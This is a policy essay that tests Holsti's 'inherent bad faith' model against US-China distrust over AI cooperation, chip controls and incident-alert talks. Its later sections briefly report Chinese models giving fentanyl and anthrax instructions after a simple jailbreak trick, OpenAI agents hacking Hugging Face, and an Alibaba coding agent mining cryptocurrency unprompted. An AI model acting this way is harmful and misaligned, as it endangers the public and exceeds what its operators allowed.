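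The climate example is weaker. De la Bruyère and Picarsic fairly contrast China's climate pledges with its new coal plants, but they also present its dominance in solar energy, which they say coal and forced labour made possible, as a threat to other countries' energy security. Someone trying to find out whether China cares about the climate might have counted its solar panels as evidence that it does. Dulles's reasoning was somewhat similar when he worried about where discharged Soviet soldiers would go to work.

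They do say that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed", so in principle China could earn it. They name nothing that would.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, needs to assume much less about China's character. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) is about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report that the essay has been influential in US policy circles and quote his warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wants the United States to build a lead big enough that it can use part of it for safety work, and then to negotiate from strength. He expects arms control to be unstable in a close race, because whoever broke an agreement first might gain a decisive advantage, and each side would fear that the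 other was about to break it.

Two states that wished each other no harm could still be caught in that trap. Aschenbrenner cares who wins, because he fears a superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but a few sincere Chinese concessions wouldn't remove the incentive to break out. So his critics do better to attack his other assumptions. Rendall and colleagues argue that he takes for granted both that China won't start a preventive war and that Washington would use its lead for safety. His forecasting record doesn't settle the matter either. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds him more convincing on trends in computing and energy than on politics.

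*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, comes closest to Holsti's model. It explains why China favours international limits on AI by arguing that "Beijing intends to cheat" and that China knows it is behind in AI models and chips and would gain by slowing everyone else down. Dulles also explained the Soviet concessions by deceit and weakness.

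Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies did not. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a poor Soviet record on arms control. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance, since the same AI model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in the model between the two uses. That last argument doesn't depend on China being especially wicked, because an unverifiable treaty is unwise with any rival a country only partly trusts.

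Dodge and Hochberg hold that China will join an arms control framework only so far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. On that view, a Chinese signature shows that Beijing expects such an advantage, and a refusal would hardly reassure anyone. The obvious costly signal would be for China to open its data centres to inspectors, but Dodge and Hochberg think inspection can't work for AI. If they are right, they would learn little from an offer of inspections. Their distrust may still be correct, but as they state it, no Chinese decision about a treaty could reduce it.

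### Whether Chinese concern is for show

An easier claim to check comes from Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official. He suggested to The Economist that China's stated worries about AI safety are performative, and that the point is "to make the Americans look bad". There is no shortage of statements to explain. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects some of them, including a vice premier's speech at Davos and an ambassador's remarks to the UN Security Council. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence.)

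Chinese concern about AI risk also appears in media for Chinese readers, which suggests that it is not only a show for foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that some Chinese experts may talk about safety to look farsighted, but that they are quite unlikely to do so primarily for an international audience. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. These sources often summarised the warnings credibly and with some urgency, though they tended to avoid subjects such as Communist Party control.

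Fedasiuk's view is better supported on China's domestic safety efforts. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites figures from Concordia AI, a Beijing research group. The number of Chinese papers published each month on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers published any safety test results alongside a release over the past year. The Economist reports that the documents for DeepSeek's v4 model left out safeguards common in American labs, but mentions some innocent explanations, such as a lack of time and money for testing.

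"Performative" therefore looks too strong for the scientists and about half right for the companies. It may still be true of some diplomats, whose job is partly to make the other side look bad. Fedasiuk's claim does have the merit of being testable. It would be much harder to maintain if every big Chinese lab published serious safety tests next year.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has drawn opposite interpretations. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, a few days after the United States published a plan for winning the AI race. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, Li warned delegates, many from developing countries, about an AI "monopoly" and urged them to join China in writing more inclusive rules.

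Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General present. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The headquarters will stay in Shanghai, but at the launch the members had not yet decided who would lead the organisation.

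China's official account is entirely about cooperation. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, emphasises a stronger voice for poorer countries and 5,000 training places for their people. A government with no advanced AI industry may reasonably want the training places, whatever China's motives.

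Dodge and Hochberg published their paper three days before the signing, so they were judging the proposal. They call it a "parallel-institution play" that uses the language of cooperation to build a structure "in which Beijing sets the rules". They say it would challenge the British and American AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The comparison is a bit off, because China already had a counterpart to those institutes, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies as the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. WAICO offers training places and includes many developing countries, so it looks more like a bid for friends and customers.

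This passage is also a problematic sample of how hawks think. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section it appears in, and that the section's ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of them. They edited the section and put their names to it, so they are responsible for its argument. But Holsti scored Dulles's words to learn how Dulles thought, and it is less clear whose thinking a score of this passage would reflect.

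Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, is nearly as suspicious, but he reasons from what Chinese leaders tell their own people. A 2017 government plan for AI put China's international standing first among the benefits, ahead of security and economic growth. When regulators later issued an AI safety framework, an official commentary said it would "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad.

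Colville and his colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, which gave them instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax in response to a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. Colville expects Beijing to put its own development ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. Yet he wants China to take part in talks, and he tells readers to test their assumptions against what China does "and hope to be surprised". That test could also show whether he is wrong about WAICO.

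Colville's evidence suggests that WAICO is both a bid for influence and a form of cooperation. States often try to gain influence by offering something useful, and a rule that helps Chinese companies sell abroad may also make their products safer. The launch is weak evidence of China's intentions, because a hostile China and a peaceful one would both like a rule-making body in Shanghai. An official who was fairly sure of China's hostility before the launch should be almost as sure after it, so the hawks are right not to be impressed.

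A rule that hurt China would be much better evidence of its intentions. Colville points out that Chinese developers commonly release their models openly, that this makes misuse hard to prevent, and that Xi Jinping has promised more open releases. Colville considers it impossible that China will reverse this policy. If WAICO adopted limits on releasing dangerous models and China enforced them on its own companies, he would have to revise much of his argument.

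The other hawks' likely response is harder to predict. De la Bruyère and Picarsic expected China to help write international agreements and use them against the United States. Dodge and Hochberg object that China is setting up an organisation of its own. These complaints come from different people, so neither pair is inconsistent. But someone who accepted both would fault China for joining other countries' schemes or starting its own, and would think even worse of it for staying out altogether.

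### What the critics claim

People compare this rivalry to the Cold War often enough that He and Heeks reviewed the literature on the comparison in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*. Most critics of the race story, though, argue that China isn't racing, which is a different point from Holsti's.

Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes in his chapter "The most dangerous fiction" (2026) that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite a 2024 post by the journalist Garrison Lovely, "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*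 (2025) quotes at length a similar view, that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

*Against Aschenbrenner* adds that such stories can come true, and that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by treating AI as a matter of national survival. Rendall and colleagues share this worry because China might feel compelled to start racing if it isn't already.

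Rendall and colleagues could be right or wrong about the race regardless of whether any American has misread a Chinese concession. If China turned out to have a huge secret AGI programme, they would be mistaken, but an American who would have dismissed any Chinese offer, whatever it contained, would still have held a closed belief that happened to be right. An analyst may also overestimate China's ambitions because of bad information and be ready to correct the error. Rendall and colleagues further suspect that some Americans exaggerate the threat on purpose. That would be dishonest, but Holsti's model doesn't cover it, because these people don't believe what they say.

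The critics get closer to Holsti when they discuss the claim that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing commonly make this claim and so see no point in trying diplomacy. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, calls this the "but China" endpoint and estimates that about half of American arguments over AI policy end this way. For example, someone proposes a safety standard, and someone else replies that China will never slow down. Taken literally, this means that nothing Americans do affects China's conduct, so a Chinese offer to slow down together must be either meaningless or a trick. Few people probably mean it so literally, but habitually arguing this way lets them skip the question of what China has offered.

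Another episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Chinese AI*, comes closest to Holsti's point. It asks why a country supposedly doing everything it can to win the race would refuse to buy Nvidia's H20 chips once Washington allowed their sale, and suggests that this "should at least give us pause before assuming the worst". This is a good question, but China might also have refused because it wants to make all its own chips, and the Carnegie Endowment finds that it is pursuing self-sufficiency in AI. A country seeking self-sufficiency might be peaceful or preparing for a long contest.

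### Chinese suspicion of American offers

Chinese commentators read American offers in much the same way. After the two governments agreed to resume AI safety talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke, who reports the warning, thinks it shows Beijing's biggest concern. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, describes a Chinese state media op-ed that similarly accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

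Some Chinese suspicion extends to the words Americans use about AI risk. An article from Tsinghua CISS argues that when Americans talk about "existential risks" from "frontier models", they present their own technology giants as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The Economist reports that some in China fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to get at their technical secrets. American hawks have the same fear about China.

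Treating an adversary's offer to talk about a shared danger as evidence of a plot resembles Dulles's reasoning, but the Chinese suspicion has a solid basis, as his sometimes did. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China in the name of national security, and Dodge and Hochberg openly recommend denying AI capability to China "as broadly as possible". A Chinese official who believes that some influential Americans want to hold China back is correct. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that China's "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left officials wary of deals that might lock the country into second-tier status, and that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power.

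A single state-linked account such as Yuyuan Tantian is not a reliable guide to what the Chinese government thinks, just as Dulles's speeches in 1956 were not a reliable guide to his private opinion. The account may have been setting out a bargaining position before the talks. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and in the same remarks he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Credible summaries of Western safety warnings in Chinese media also suggest that many people in China take the danger seriously, including some who distrust the Americans warning them about it.

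## Whether the model explains resistance to cooperation on AI

Despite suspicion on both sides, the American and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about AI. They agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit what either builds, and President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown outright. According to the inherent bad faith model, American officials resist cooperation because they have decided in advance what any Chinese offer means. But people who have not prejudged China's offers might also resist, for at least four other reasons.

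### What each explanation predicts

Opponents of cooperation might distrust China because of what it has done. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless". Its commerce ministry also defended distillation as standard industry behaviour and threatened to retaliate if Washington penalised Chinese labs, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The two replies are slightly at odds, though a government can consistently deny malice and defend the technique.

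An official who trusted China less after 8 September was responding to evidence. If the accusation is true, Chinese companies will copy American models to catch up, and their government will probably let them. But the accusation is much weaker evidence about whether China would warn the United States of a model that had escaped its developers' control, since China has nothing obvious to gain from letting such a model spread. Unlike a closed belief, distrust based on conduct should rise and fall with that conduct and be strongest on the subjects where China has misbehaved.

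The security dilemma, in which both sides arm out of fear, can arise without misconduct by either. AI makes it worse because the same model can serve civilians and soldiers. Anthropic, an American company, alleged in September that people from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans into its commercial model, Claude. An American official who sees a Chinese lab release a better coding assistant can't tell how much the improvement will help with cyberattacks, and a Chinese official watching an American lab has the same problem.

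Both governments describe themselves as defending. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote that "certain countries" could now use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiates with China on trade and AI, calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But Trump's reason for refusing a slowdown was that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who wants to win for the sake of winning isn't in a security dilemma, because he would carry on even if he knew his rival was harmless.

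Verification could matter more than any of this. Suppose an official thinks China would keep a treaty limiting AI with a probability of 70%. Put the benefit of a treaty that both sides keep at 3 and the harm from undetected cheating at 10 (all these figures are invented). The expected value of signing is

$$0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 10 = -0.9,$$

so the official should refuse. If inspectors would catch half of all cheating early enough to prevent the harm, the value becomes $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 10 = +0.6$, and the official should sign. The official's opinion of China is the same in both cases. Someone who reasons this way will accept measures that need no checking and refuse limits that nobody can check, whichever country proposes them.

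Finally, some people gain from the story of a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge that actors associated with the United States constructed the story raises the suspicion that they did so for gain, but commercial interests are mixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". He has advocated blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China and cracking down on distillation, both of which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he also called for a global slowdown, which would presumably restrain Anthropic too. Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy to delay China's AI development. That interpretation has some basis, since China has only an estimated one-seventh of America's computing power and Amodei wants to restrict its access to more.

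Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize for an AI deal, which he compared to "a one-page document". Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, has an interest in selling them to China. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, cite a New York Times report that a senior Commerce Department official, Jeff Kessler, stopped an investigation into one of Nvidia's customers after the company intervened. If that's right, industry influence worked against the hawks. An explanation based on financial interests has to specify whose interests, and it predicts that people will change their position when those interests change.

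| Explanation of the resistance | What should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Inherent bad faith | Nothing that China does |
| Justified distrust | Better conduct by China |
| Security dilemma | A way to tell civilian AI from military AI |
| Difficulty of verification | Better inspection |
| Commercial or political interest | A change in who gains |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, even of the same person, but they imply different policies. Spending a lot on better inspection would make sense if verification is the obstacle, but it would achieve almost nothing if American officials would dismiss whatever the inspectors found.

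### The official talks from 2024 to 2026

Alongside the 2024 talks, the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Neither has an obvious wish to let a computer start a nuclear war, so the agreement gave people little reason to change their minds about either country's intentions. Official talks on AI then stopped until 2026.

The talks failed mostly for ordinary reasons. The Americans wanted to focus on technical matters, while the Chinese wanted a broader discussion. Seth Center, who led the American team, complains that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" doesn't suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. American veterans of the talks also say it is hard to tell whether their Chinese counterparts have authority to negotiate. China has long avoided bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it is behind, and it often asked the United States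 to ease its chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. Holsti's model, when applied to American beliefs about China, can't explain China's part of the resistance.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, although Lim and Kok note that they didn't formalise the idea then. American officials hoped to hold at least one dedicated round before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and wanted a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. After many delays, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, instead discussed AI as one item in trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry counts that as the two countries' first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

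On 20 September, after meeting He, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The distillation accusation had come twelve days earlier. It would be odd for American officials who thought every dealing with China was a trap to propose a new one then. The timing also fits slightly poorly with the explanation that resistance is a response to China's conduct, because cooperation increased just after the worst news about China. But an official who distrusts Chinese companies over copying can still want to hear about accidents, and an alert system doesn't need inspectors.

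The two governments confirmed the plan at the end of Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The governments promised another exchange in or by November and a channel for reporting incidents. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the dialogue "integral" to a constructive relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

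On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against any "illusions" about their differences. A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

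Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. That is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement, but he also described it as covering "major" military actions. Neither government can easily check whether the other has kept humans involved. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

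Everything on this list is a statement of principle or a way of communicating. We would expect roughly this if verification is difficult, but we would also expect it if the president wants to stay ahead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, a reason that would be just as strong if he believed everything Xi said.

Trump therefore looks like a poor match for Holsti's model. In Shenzhen he called Xi "my friend" and told him that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Compliments at a summit are weak evidence of what a leader believes, but Trump still uses public appearances to advertise his friendship with Xi, whereas Dulles used them to warn that Soviet friendliness was dangerous.

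### Chip sales

Washington also lets China buy some advanced American chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, was the best that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. A week earlier he had put the limit at the older H100, according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). China has ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to its effort to build its own chips. He added that China was probably many years behind.

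Selling China the means to train better AI doesn't refute the claim that American officials hold a closed belief about China. Someone convinced of China's hostility might still sell for the money, or to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, just as Dulles signed the Austrian treaty while thinking badly of Soviet motives.

This defence makes the model less useful for explaining resistance to cooperation. If people who presume bad faith may also sell chips, hold talks and sign agreements, their presumption is a poor guide to what they will do. To explain policy, Holsti's model needs a further claim about when a hostile interpretation leads someone to refuse a deal. Without one, a supporter of the model could make the same mistake as Dulles, by counting every refusal as proof of the closed belief and every concession as merely tactical.

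The government's latest restrictions are easier to explain by conduct. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted China's remote access to American chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users, and that sales of chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. The rule followed suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had diverted advanced chips to China. Megaspeed says it takes export law "extremely seriously".

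An official can decide to close a loophole that someone seems to be using without having any theory of China's character. China called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in response, so each government had a new grievance against the other two days before their presidents met.

### From one leader to a government

A defender of the model can reply that governments contain several factions. A theory of one man's mind may then fit particular hawks without fitting the United States as a whole, and American policy would be inconsistent because those hawks win only some arguments. Trump described such a split in November, when he said that one of his advisers wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted "a blowup", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

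He was talking about Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi and Caputo's sources say that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick to act against Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025, and that he resisted because he feared escalating the trade war. They also describe Bessent confronting Lutnick over this in the White House Situation Room, which the Commerce Department denies. The department had not added a company to its blacklist, the Entity List, in more than a year. It issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, referring to the department's export control bureau, says "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

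The factions are real, but they don't divide neatly into people who presume bad faith and people who don't. Bessent pushed for tighter chip limits and also runs the talks with China. Lutnick resisted the limits, apparently because he feared a trade war, which he could fear without having a good opinion of the Chinese government. Neither man's policy shows how he would interpret a Chinese concession. Finding that out would take a study like Holsti's of Dulles, tracking what each man says about China over several years as China's behaviour changes.

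Even then, a closed belief only matters if its owner can affect the outcome. Suppose that $n$ officials can each block an agreement, and that each has an independent probability $q$ of presuming bad faith and using the block. The probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If any one of five officials can block cooperation, and each has a 20% chance of holding the belief, the chance that at least one will hold it is about 67%. A government in which most people would give China a fair hearing can therefore still behave like Dulles. If the president overrules everyone, only the president's belief counts. These figures are invented, and officials who work together are unlikely to form their views independently, but the belief's effect can clearly depend heavily on which office its holder occupies.

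The dispute over chips shows that resistance within the US government can also favour China. The Jerusalem Post cites a Washington Post report that Trump told Lutnick three times to pursue more restrictions and that Lutnick pushed back each time. Congress, by contrast, has pushed for tighter controls. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and some senators want the power to review licences for advanced chips. Even a president who trusted Xi completely would have to deal with this pressure from Congress.

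China isn't a single actor. Several agencies oversee AI there, which makes it hard for Americans to work out whom to negotiate with. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the Communist Party might be ready to set up a "leading group" to centralise decisions. The distillation accusation is about companies whose government probably knew what they were doing, which doesn't mean it ordered them to do it. An American who treats any Chinese company's actions as state policy will find plenty of support for a low opinion of China, and will tend to discount the people in Beijing who worry about AI risks.

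### Talking without trust

Some former American officials defend the talks without claiming that China is trustworthy. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the embassy in Beijing, calls dialogue "self-preservation". She says it shows the United States "where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Without talks, she says, the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone learn how to exploit them.

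Someone convinced of Chinese bad faith could accept Chu's whole argument. The resumption of talks is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it first appears, since Washington may be talking to China partly to watch it. Chu's argument also gives Chinese officials a good reason to be suspicious, because Chu openly recommends government talks as a source of intelligence. American officials allege that China sends spies to the unofficial meetings of academics and retired officials held alongside those talks, and both sides' suspicions may be correct.

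If Chinese officials only repeat prepared points, as Center found, the Americans won't learn much about Chinese laboratories from an afternoon with them. Reports of actual incidents should be more useful. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, points out that an alert system requires the two sides only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that only one Chinese warning in ten is true, and that ignoring a true warning is 100 times as bad as checking a warning. Ignoring a warning is then, on average, ten times as bad as checking it, so it's worth checking even when it is probably false. This argument fails if false warnings do serious harm themselves, for example by tricking the Americans into shutting down something important or revealing what they can detect. A sceptic who makes that objection should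 explain how the trick would work.

Earlier lines of communication have been unreliable. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, doubts that an AI channel would do much to reduce competition, and he notes that the plan leaves out the private sector. This is a serious gap because companies will often know about an accident first. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government can't warn others about an event like that until someone reports it.

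The channel could eventually test Holsti's model better than any summit has. Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being instructed to. If the Chinese government promptly reported a much more serious and embarrassing failure, it would be revealing something that a hostile state would rather hide, and American officials would have to decide whether to count that in China's favour.
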